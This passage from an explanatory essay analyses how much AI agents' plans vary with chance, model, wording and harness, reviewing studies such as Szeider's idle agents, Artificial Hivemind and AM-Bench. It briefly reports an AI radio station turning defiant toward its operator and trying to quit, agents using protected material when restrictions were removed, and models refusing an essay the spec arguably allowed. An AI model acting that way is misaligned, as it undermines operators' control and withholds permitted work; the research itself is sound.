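Plans are 0.66 apart when both the model and the wording differ. The distance falls to 0.48 when only the wording differs, so the model contributes 0.18. It falls to 0.60 when only the model differs, so the wording contributes 0.06. Chance variation between repeated runs contributes 0.40, and the remaining 0.02 is the interaction between model and wording. As shares of 0.66, chance accounts for 61%, the model for 27%, the wording for 9% and the interaction for 3%.

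The averages can hide a model whose plans vary much more than the others', so the measure that gave 0.40 should also be reported separately for each model.

### More wordings or more runs

Educational testing had this kind of problem long before language models, because a pupil's mark depends on the examiner, the questions and the day. Generalizability theory, the statistical approach developed for it, estimates the variance from each source in a pilot study, then projects how precise a larger study would be with more examiners, questions or days. Messing adapts the theory to language models, with wordings, models and repeated calls among the sources of variance.

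Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model like C starts with fundraising across all the ways the director might have phrased her mandate. If the two wordings in the example are a random sample of those, the estimated variance between wordings for one model is 0.05, and the variance between runs is 0.16. With $W$ wordings and $R$ runs of each, the standard error of the model's rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{W} + \frac{0.16}{WR}}.$$

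A hundred runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.23. Ten runs of each of ten wordings also take a hundred runs, but the standard error is 0.08. Raising the single wording to a thousand runs would only bring the error down to 0.22, since extra runs do nothing about the choice of wording. (Two wordings are far too few for a trustworthy estimate of the 0.05, so a real pilot would need more.)

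Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When one model judged the answers with one prompt, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, less often than with 100. The extra data narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and prompt, which was slightly off the target.

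### Shares measured in practice

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossed experiment of this kind on open-ended requests. The researchers asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and taking 100 samples for each combination of model and prompt, or 12,000 responses in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. They used the same formula as in the fundraising example.

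| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The 36.43% includes more than sensitivity to wording, because only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the baseline. Five others were new strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or warning it against generic ideas. These prompts ask for originality much more forcefully, so part of the increase in originality comes from the model following the instruction. Applying the formula to the published averages and standard deviations for only the baseline and the four minor variations attributes roughly 10% of the variation to wording, 66% to the model, 6% to the interaction between them and 18% to repeated sampling.

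Even some of the minor variations changed what the instruction asked for. The one labelled a phrasing change asked for ideas "beyond typical uses", which the baseline did not, and it had the highest originality of the five. Another told models to leave out titles and colons, and the proportion of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points, even though the change seemed to concern only formatting.

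The experiment also tested lists of ideas for one object, whereas an agent acts on its ideas and reads the results. Two lists can have the same originality score without sharing any ideas, so the shares do not measure the content of goals.

Research on agents has measured how rewording a task affects success rates. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives a common measure of prompt robustness, which divides accuracy on paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the original ones and caps the result at 1. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, where only a narrow range of tool calls is valid. Several models lost a lot on GAIA, whose questions leave the agent free to choose how to search the web. The paper's explanation is that a slightly different reading can lead the agent to search differently, and later steps compound the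 error. A broad mandate leaves even more freedom than GAIA, so wording probably matters more for the charity. But a ratio of success rates would not show this effect if the publicity plan and the leaflet plan both succeeded.

*Brittlebench* separates the effect of wording from the difficulty of the question. For one model on one set of questions, let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under variant $j$, and let $\bar Y_i$ be its average on that question. Then

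$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar Y_i)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{wording}}.$$

A question adds nothing to the wording term if the model gets it right under every variant, and adds the most if the model gets it right under half of them. The wording term made up roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

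Those shares are upper limits, as Romanou and colleagues say, because they ran each variant once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance. With one run per wording in the fundraising example, the same method would attribute 74.7% of the variance to wording, when wording and its interaction with the model account for 10.1%. Much of the brittleness in *Brittlebench* also came from typos and stray quotation marks. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.38 percentage points at worst, averaged over six benchmarks, though they lowered GPT-5's by 5.66.

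Nguyen and Ahmad did separate chance from wording. They measured how much each of 12 models varied over ten random seeds with one wording, and over 30 wordings of the system prompt, which combined three tones with ten ways of describing the respondent. They then compared that noise with the spread between models:

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}.$$

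The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of a model and a question. In those cases, a single answer is weak evidence of how the model differs from the others. The ratio is designed to be harsh, because it adds the standard deviations of independent sources of noise even though the noise partly cancels. The setup allowed Claude Sonnet 4.6 no random variation, which lowers its ratio by fixing the seed term at zero. Nguyen and Ahmad stress that a low ratio shows only that answers are reliable. A model could give the same answer under all 30 wordings without that answer reflecting any values.

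The person or model that codes the plans is another source of variation. When Messing had three models judge the safety of 141 responses, differences between the judges, together with the judges' interactions with the responses and prompts, made up 73% of the variance in the overall result. The wording of the judges' prompt on its own contributed less than 0.5%. If a different model coded each agent's plans, differences between the coders would show up as differences between the agents. Every coder should therefore label at least a sample of the plans from every model and wording.

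### Why shares do not transfer

The model's share of the variation depends on which models and wordings the experiment includes. If the evaluator replaces model D with a close relative of model C that starts with fundraising at rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the model's share falls from 25.3% to 1.1%, although model C has not changed. Changing the wordings also changes the share. Leaving out the five strategy prompts raised the models' share of the variation in originality from 41% to about 66%.

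Small samples of wordings also make the shares very uncertain. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons under several prompting methods, and divided up the error in predicting how much the pupils learned. The median estimate of the prompt's own share was 2%, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%. They warn that the estimates depend on the models, prompts, rating items and transcripts they sampled.

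How much of the variance comes from each source also depends on what the evaluator scores. In the same responses, repeated sampling accounted for about a tenth of the variance in originality and a third of the variance in the number of ideas. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which covers reasoning tasks, repeated sampling accounted for about 1%. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and differences between the texts explained 34.4% of the variance on average, but only 4% for one of the qualities scored.

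Even with the same data, the method of calculation changes the answer. The table gives three sets of shares for the fundraising example.

| Method | Model | Wording | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, for these models and wordings only | 25.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 64.6% |
| Variance, treating them as samples from larger sets | 36.4% | 12.1% | 3.0% | 48.5% |
| Entropy in bits | 19.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 71.0% |

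All of these are correct. The top row suits a director choosing between models C and D. The middle row estimates how much models and phrasings in general would differ, but two of each are too few for a reliable estimate. Messing treats wordings as a sample but models as fixed, reasoning that evaluators usually pick their models deliberately. Messing's shares also describe the uncertainty in an average over many runs, where chance mostly cancels out, so they are not comparable with Haase and colleagues' shares for single responses.

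A large interaction is a more basic problem, because then there is no single "model share" to estimate. Suppose model C starts with fundraising in 90% of plans under wording 1 and 10% under wording 2, and model D does the reverse. Both models and both wordings average 50%, so the model and the wording each account for none of the variance on their own, and the interaction accounts for 64%. Yet under either wording alone, the model explains 64% of the variance, and which model starts with fundraising more often depends on the wording.

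Real results contain milder versions of this interaction between model and wording. In the plastic-bottle experiment, Grok 4.1 was the most original of the 12 models when told that it was the most creative person on the planet, but eleventh when told to think step by step. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second under every prompt. Averages over many models can also hide one model's sensitivity to wording. One of the least noisy questions in Nguyen and Ahmad's survey was whether homosexuality is justifiable, because several models gave the highest rating every time. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of 29 rewordings. When the interaction is this large, evaluators should report each model's rate under each wording, because an average wouldn't describe any actual model.

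## Giving one instruction to different models

Suppose the charity's director tries a second model on the same sentence and gets a different plan. The two models may tend towards different aims, but the first model might also have written that plan on another run. To find out, an evaluator runs each model several times with the same mandate, harness, tools and files, so that any difference between the two models' plans comes from the models or from chance. The differences among one model's plans show how much chance contributes. If the two models differ by clearly more than that, the extra difference must come from the models.

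With fewer runs, the gap between models must be larger to be distinguished from chance. If model A opens the Saturday session in eight runs out of ten and model B in two, shuffling the model labels among the twenty runs produces a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. With three runs each, even the largest possible gap, where one model opens the session in every run and the other in none, occurs in 10% of shuffles.

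### Keeping everything but the model fixed

Many comparisons change the harness along with the model. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent thirty hours on a simulated island, choosing their own activities. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 started under identical conditions but took up varied activities. The study also ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, but each model used a different coding tool as its harness (Claude Code, Codex or Kimi Code). This is a fair way to compare products, but it can't show whether a difference between Opus and GPT-5.5 comes from the models or from the tools' system prompts.

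A comparison of hosted models measures each model together with anything its provider adds, even when the evaluator uses the same software for every model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics mainly to a separate classifier that Anthropic ran alongside Opus to block dangerous requests. One of the blocked requests asked for a study plan in synthetic biology.

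### Agents told to do what they want

When an instruction specifies less, more of the plan has to come from elsewhere. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested the extreme case by giving agents no task. The experiment ran six models from four companies three times each. The system prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles. In each cycle the agent could store and search notes in memory and send messages to a human operator. It ended the cycle by writing a note to itself, which became the input to the next one.

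Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent built projects. One o3 agent, for example, designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies and wrote a simulation to test it, although it could not run the code. In four runs, the agent studied its own cognition. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes instead, then analysed the failed prediction. In the other seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. One Claude Opus agent, for example, compared its identity to a jazz improvisation.

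| Model | Projects | Study of own cognition | Philosophy of own nature | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1.54 |

These counts give an entropy of 1.54 bits for all 18 runs together, while the entropy of each model's own runs averages 0.57 bits across the six models. The difference, 0.97 bits, is the mutual information between the model and the pattern. Knowing the model therefore appears to remove 63% of the uncertainty about what the agent will do.

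Much of that 0.97 would appear even if all six models were identical, because three runs per model is a very small sample. With $K$ patterns, $M$ models and $N$ runs in total, the usual approximation for the amount expected by chance is

$$\frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{2 \times 5}{2 \times 18 \times \ln 2} \approx 0.40 \text{ bits}.$$

The approximation is meant for larger samples and is too low here. Averaging over every possible reshuffling of the 18 labels gives 0.55 bits. Subtracting that from the measured 0.97 bits leaves about 0.42 bits, or 28% of the total. The models probably differ, since only about 1.2% of reshufflings give 0.97 bits or more, but 63% greatly overstates the difference.

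Szeider describes the models that showed one pattern in every run as deterministic, but three runs are too few to establish that. By the formula for identical runs, the other patterns could still have a combined probability of up to 63% after three identical runs.

The models also ran at low temperatures, from 0 to 0.2, which probably makes them look more consistent, and more distinct from each other, than they would be in ordinary use. Other settings varied from model to model. For instance, Sonnet could write at most 1,200 tokens at a time, and Opus 4,096.

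The prompt also steered agents toward investigating themselves. It called the agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it existed in cycles and described its notes to itself. The agent had only its own memory and the operator to work with, so an agent that investigated itself was more or less following instructions. The comparison between models is still valid because they all received the same prompt, but the fact that 11 of the 18 agents investigated themselves is weak evidence of what agents do with free time in general.

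Agents behave differently when they have something else to look at. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed self-directed agents in public-service scenarios with records they could read. Over 93,594 turns, exploring the environment made up 84.1% of what they did and reflection 6.2%. When the instructions were open-ended, 96.9% of runs read the records, but only 18.7% produced a piece of work or a task of the agent's own choosing. When the instructions gave an explicit task, 86.0% of runs produced something, but only 50.0% read the records.

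The operator was another source of differences in Szeider's experiment. The average number of messages an agent sent the operator per run ranged from 0.7 for o3 to 8.3 for Sonnet, so some agents got far more human input than others. That input could affect what an agent did. One Gemini agent picked emergence as its first topic after the operator told it that the aim was to see what "emerges" when an agent is free. The content of the operator's replies doesn't come from the model, although how often an agent writes to the operator is a property of the model.

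The three patterns came from reading the runs afterwards. The paper reports no coding rules or second coder, and some labels look debatable. For example, the only Grok run labelled a "project" was a simulation of emotions that Szeider says had philosophical undertones. Relabelling that run as philosophy raises the models' share of the entropy from 63% to 70%.

The contrast between models is better supported if we merge the two self-directed patterns, so that each run is coded as either building something or examining oneself. GPT-5 and o3 built something in all six of their runs, while the other four models did so in only one of twelve. With this coding, the model accounts for 0.81 of 0.96 bits, or 84%, and only 0.6% of reshufflings give a share that high. The prompt and the near-zero temperatures affect both this result and the three-way one.

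### Six months on the radio

Longer runs make a model's habits easier to see, but early accidents can also have larger effects over time. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes an experiment by Andon Labs, an AI start-up that published its own account in May 2026. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each ran one station. They had the same starting prompt, a $20 budget, and control over the music, the money and contact with listeners.

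The stations ended up very different. Claude's station took up political activism after a fatal shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis, spent the rest of its budget on protest songs and later tried to quit. Gemini's used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" up to 229 times a day. Grok's repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days. GPT's acted as a quiet curator and mentioned real political figures or bodies an average of 1.3 times a day, while each of the other stations made more than 100 such mentions on several days.

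One station per model is too few to show that the four models have different personalities. Without a second Claude station, we can't tell whether Claude usually turns to activism in this setting or just happened to do so once. Andon Labs thinks the choice of event was "probably arbitrary" and that other news would have led to the same behaviour over a different cause. That may well be right, in which case the activism came from the model and only the topic was due to chance, but testing this would require more stations.

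The accumulating history makes this worse. If a model can read its earlier broadcasts, a phrase that appears by chance in the first week can become a habit because it is already in the history. The stations' inputs also became different over time. Andon Labs sent automated encouragement to keep Claude's station going, and the model treated the messages as coming from an authority and became defiant.

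The models also changed. Claude's station began on Haiku 4.5 and has run on Opus 4.7 since April, apparently with more stable results. Grok's station switched to Grok 4.3 in May, and only about 3% of its 5,404 messages after that contained spoken text. These abrupt changes suggest that the model matters, but each station switched models only once, and Andon Labs has since replaced the harness too.

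A better way to handle a long history is to copy it and give the copies to different models. Szeider did this after the tenth cycle, giving each of the 18 histories to each of the six models. Each model treated the history as its own and rated its own level of conscious experience from 1 to 10. Across the same 18 histories, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Sonnet's 6.9. In the published averages, the model giving the rating accounts for about 49% of the variance and the model that produced the history for 29%. The rest comes from chance and particular pairings of the two.

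The same swap would work for the charity, even though these ratings aren't plans and aren't reliable evidence about consciousness. An evaluator could stop an agent halfway, copy its notes and the shared folder, and have two models finish the job several times each. Both models would start from the same history, so it could not explain any consistent difference in what they did next.

### When different models give the same answer

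Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. They compared the answers using embeddings and found that different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

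To interpret a similarity of 0.8, we need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to different requests, which is around 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is far too low, because any two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They propose instead comparing answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They measured this similarity in Jiang and colleagues' data, sorting the answers by idea once with a language model and once with a clustering algorithm.

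| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

An embedding similarity above 0.8 does not show that two answers contain the same idea. A known problem with embeddings is that two plans can score as similar because they share a topic, even if their aims differ.

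Some repetition remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. However, that figure comes from their test of how much each model repeats itself, under a sampling method intended to increase variety, so it is better evidence of repetition within models than of agreement between them.

The stronger evidence of agreement comes from coding the ideas directly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the answers in the 43-model data from Jiang and colleagues. Weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the 43-model answers, which contradicts the original description of two main clusters, "river" and "weaver". The current version of *Artificial Hivemind*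 more cautiously describes two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. The models still agreed a great deal, since one idea dominated across dozens of them. However, time was an unusually favourable example for finding agreement, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Nobody has settled whether models agree with each other more than people would. Time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but dropped them because they suspected that most came from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks, models' responses resemble each other much more than people's do. The size of the effect probably can't be firmly estimated yet, and none of these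 experiments involved agents making plans.

Models that agree in this way can still differ. Suppose models A and B both begin 80% of their charity plans with social media. In the other 20%, A begins by translating the leaflets and B by recruiting volunteers. Knowing which model wrote a plan then removes only 0.2 bits of uncertainty about its first step. If the mandate allowed eight equally acceptable first steps, it left 3 bits open, and the preference that the two models share accounts for 2.08 of them. An evaluator could therefore report either difference or similarity between these models, depending on which they looked for.

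A shared default can also depend on the instruction. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Why models are not independent samples

When plans from six models share a subgoal, the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the models learned from overlapping sources. Companies train them on much of the same public internet, so if most online advice for small charities recommends a newsletter, every model will have been trained on that advice. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the output of another and can pass habits on directly. Companies also tend to refine their models in similar ways, by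 rewarding answers that human raters or other models rate as helpful.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests shared data, similar feedback training and similar architecture to explain why models make the same forecasting errors. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic text. Neither paper tests these causes, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

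*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives better evidence that the overlap exists. It looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after the analysis allowed for company. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Still, the result for accurate models suggests that choosing the best model from each company adds less variety than one might hope.

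The forecasting result is weaker evidence of shared training than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Because it defines each model's error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, the errors would correlate even if the forecasts were independent. If half the questions resolved yes, two forecasters who guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, would have errors that correlate at 0.8.

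Models from the same company may behave alike, which can change how an experiment should be interpreted. In Szeider's study, six of the seven project runs came from GPT-5 and o3, both made by OpenAI. Without those two models, the remaining 12 runs give 0.43 bits of mutual information between model and pattern, about the same as the average of 0.44 bits after reshuffling their labels. The study is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI's 2025 models behaved differently from the others in this harness, but not that all six models have distinct characters, or even that the other four differ from one another. Any comparison of models could include a quick check that repeats the calculation with each company left out in turn.

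### Using disagreement to find gaps in the rules

Zhang and colleagues used the dependence between models to look for gaps in the rules they share. OpenAI publishes a model spec, a long document of rules for how its models should behave, and trains its models to follow it. If several models trained on the same spec respond to a request in opposite ways, the spec may not settle what to do. Similarly, if models produce different plans from the director's sentence, that sentence may have left the choice open.

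To find such requests, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. Twelve models answered, and Claude 4 Opus scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement on the request. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, so at least two models' scores must have differed by three or more points.

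Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with the spec. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind, with unclear cases counted as failures.

| Responses of the five models | Random requests | High disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

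Zhang and colleagues focus on the bottom row because when every response to a request fails, the rules may contradict each other. For example, helping with a risky but possibly legitimate research question can break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. Requests on which every response failed were 4.6 times as common under high disagreement. They rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

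In 77% of the high-disagreement requests, at least one response complied and at least one did not. In many of these cases, the rules may have been clear enough, and some models may have failed to follow them. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find requests worth reading, but it does not measure how many gaps the rules have. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since the formula uses only one response per model.

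The top row is the closest match to an open mandate. When a user asked for instructions for building self-defence tools, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested legal alternatives and safety measures, while others only refused. The judges passed all of these responses, so the rules left the amount of help up to the model.

All of these percentages depend on judges who often disagreed. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. If a single judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. The judge o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science.

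The responses also differed by company. Ethical responsibility appeared more often in responses from Claude models, efficiency and professional excellence in those from OpenAI's models, and emotional depth in those from Gemini and Grok. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company did not group together. A model whose answers favour efficiency would plausibly also plan differently for the charity, but answers to dilemmas don't show that. Claude 4 Opus assigned the value labels, which is a reason to have people check a sample.

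Searching for disagreement between models misses any departure from the rules that all of them make. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. On Zhang and colleagues' reading, they should have written it, because the spec requires models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. That reading is debatable, since the spec also requires factual accuracy. But because the models agreed, this possible violation came to light only when their responses were compared with the text of the spec.

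## Removing information from the instruction to see what the model supplies

Evaluators start with an instruction detailed enough to settle most of the plan, delete one element or make it vague, then run the agent again and record how it handles the missing information. This can reveal an aim that every model adds, which comparing models would miss. For example, if every model still plans a newsletter after the evaluator deletes the request for one, the plans did not depend on the request.

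### Four responses to a gap

Suppose the charity's director writes a longer instruction: "Advise more households this year, open a Saturday session in the neighbouring town, and don't spend the reserve fund." The evaluator deletes the part about the Saturday session.

| Response | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Restores the element | Plans a Saturday session anyway |
| Replaces it | Sets up an evening phone line instead |
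| Omits it | Leaves the charity's hours and area as they are |
| Asks | Asks whether to offer advice outside the town |

The evaluator also needs runs with the complete instruction, because agents sometimes ignore stated goals. If the agent plans the session in 95% of runs when told to and in 60% when not, the request accounts for 35 percentage points. The other 60 come from the model, the harness or a clue in the environment, such as the spreadsheet of last year's callers. If also deleting the spreadsheet lowers the rate to 20%, the file and the model's readiness to act on it together account for 40 points. Moving the model to another harness would show how much of the remaining 20 points depends on the system prompt and tools. These figures depend on the order of the deletions, since removing the spreadsheet while keeping the request would probably change the rate very little.

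The evaluator should leave out required subgoals, such as logging in to the website, because any agent would restore them.

### Requirements that models meet unasked

Yang and colleagues used this method on single answers, leaving each of their 60 requirements out of half of the prompts. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by up to 93.1%. The average is fairly small because in 41.1% of cases the models met the unstated requirement almost every time.

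For requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, that figure was 65.2%, so developers seem to ask for many things they would get anyway. Finding a goal in both the instruction and the plan is therefore weak evidence that the instruction produced it.

Models were less reliable on these defaults than on stated requirements. Their performance on the defaults varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt, perhaps because other requirements in the prompt influenced it. A default measured in one version of a model may also be gone in the next. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, models got more than 20% worse at 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The GPT-4o update that made outputs harder to skim also made them 14% less likely to mention customer support.

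The 41.1% figure depends on which requirements were on the list. GPT-4o proposed them, partly by extracting them from published prompts and partly by brainstorming, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important. Models may be unusually good at meeting requirements that a model thought of, which would raise the figure. But GPT-4o also proposed some requirements after looking for faults in smaller models' outputs, which would lower it.

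### Choosing what to delete

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated the choice of what to remove from longer agent tasks. A language model splits the instruction into segments and labels each as a goal, a constraint, an input or context. It then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is whether removing the segment would make the task fail, and guessability is whether the agent could infer it. The segments to remove first are those with the highest

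$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

In the director's instruction, "don't spend the reserve fund" might score 1 for criticality and 0.5 for guessability, giving it a priority of 0.5. If "in the neighbouring town" is easy to infer from the spreadsheet, that segment has a guessability of 1 and a priority of 0.

This ranking suits a test of whether agents ask for help, which is what Pu and colleagues wanted. Someone studying what a model supplies by itself would also want the segments at the bottom of the list, because the agent is likely to restore those. The guessability score is itself a model's prediction, and it may reflect assumptions which that model shares with the agent.

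Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on the edited tasks and sorted the tasks by the results.

| Class | Result of repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the end results differ |
| Benign | Every run reaches the same successful result |
| New task | Every run reaches the same "wrong" result, which is a valid answer to the edited instruction |

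Removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" creates a new task, because "find all users" is a valid instruction on its own. Among 233 edited versions of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The small number of benign cases doesn't show that agents rarely fill gaps correctly, because the procedure favoured segments that looked hard to guess and the agents also failed many of the complete tasks. The best of the five models completed only 69.2% of those within three attempts.

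The final benchmark has 285 edited tasks, drawn from office work, software repair and the use of many external tools. On the tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the originals within three attempts but only 47% of the edited versions. It completed 78% of the edited versions when it could ask a simulated user who knew the missing facts. Part of the fall to 47% comes from task selection, because Pu and colleagues chose half of these edited tasks from the outcome-critical class. The incomplete recovery is more informative, because an agent could get the missing facts by asking the right question.

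Having a user to ask made less difference to some models on software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% of the edited tasks with or without a user to ask, compared with 96% of the originals, and it asked in 11% of runs. It presumably found some of the missing information in the code. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its completion rate on the edited tasks rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their method edits only the prompt, so an agent can sometimes recover a deleted fact by exploring its environment.

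### Removing goals, context and restrictions

Huang and colleagues give the most complete comparison of different gaps in the instruction. Each of the 48 tasks in AM-Bench has a complete version and six edited ones, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are vague or missing. Context means information such as which source to use and how to submit the result. Five models ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives averages over the models and harnesses.

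| Version of the task | Finished the job | Kept to the restrictions | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Restrictions blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

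On average across the blurred and missing versions, gaps in the goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the restrictions lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Gaps in the context lowered completion by 51.3 points and led agents to use the most computation, possibly because they spent longer finding and comparing sources.

The goal results are hard to interpret because "finished the job" always means finishing the job in the complete version. In one complete task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. The blurred version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, but the evaluator still checks for the line count, so an agent that writes an excellent paragraph about the file's contents fails. The 57.2 points therefore measure how rarely agents guess the task author's goal, and an agent that chose a better goal would get no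 credit. In 13.8% of runs, agents complete the task even though the request omits the goal, probably because the tools built for that task reveal part of it.

The restriction results have a different problem, which is that some edits added text as well as removing it. A scheduling task originally prohibited access to protected profiles and validation material. The version with missing restrictions replaces that rule with an instruction to use any such material "that appears useful". It also changes a tool's description, replacing a warning about protected credentials with an offer of the "complete validation packet". An agent that opens the packet is doing roughly what the new instruction suggests. The instructions for creating these versions allowed such additions, so the 73-point fall overstates the effect of removing a rule alone.

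Agents also seem to respond differently to a blurred goal than to a deleted one. Huang and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness called tools for an alternative goal in 72.8% of runs with a blurred goal, but in only 27.2% with a missing one. With the goal missing, it never took the final action the task required in 71.7% of runs. Across agents, requests for clarification were more than twice as common when the goal was missing as when it was blurred. Pu and colleagues similarly observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while a complete deletion could make the gap easier to notice. An evaluator who wants to see which goals a model substitutes should therefore blur the original goal, because deleting it may mostly show whether the agent stops.

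Agents that stop before finishing don't always ask for clarification. Of 141 runs by GLM-5.3 in Codex with a missing goal, 112 kept to the restrictions but did not finish. The agent asked for clarification in 55 of these but not in the other 57. A benchmark that recorded only failure would not distinguish the two groups.

### What agents do when the target is vague

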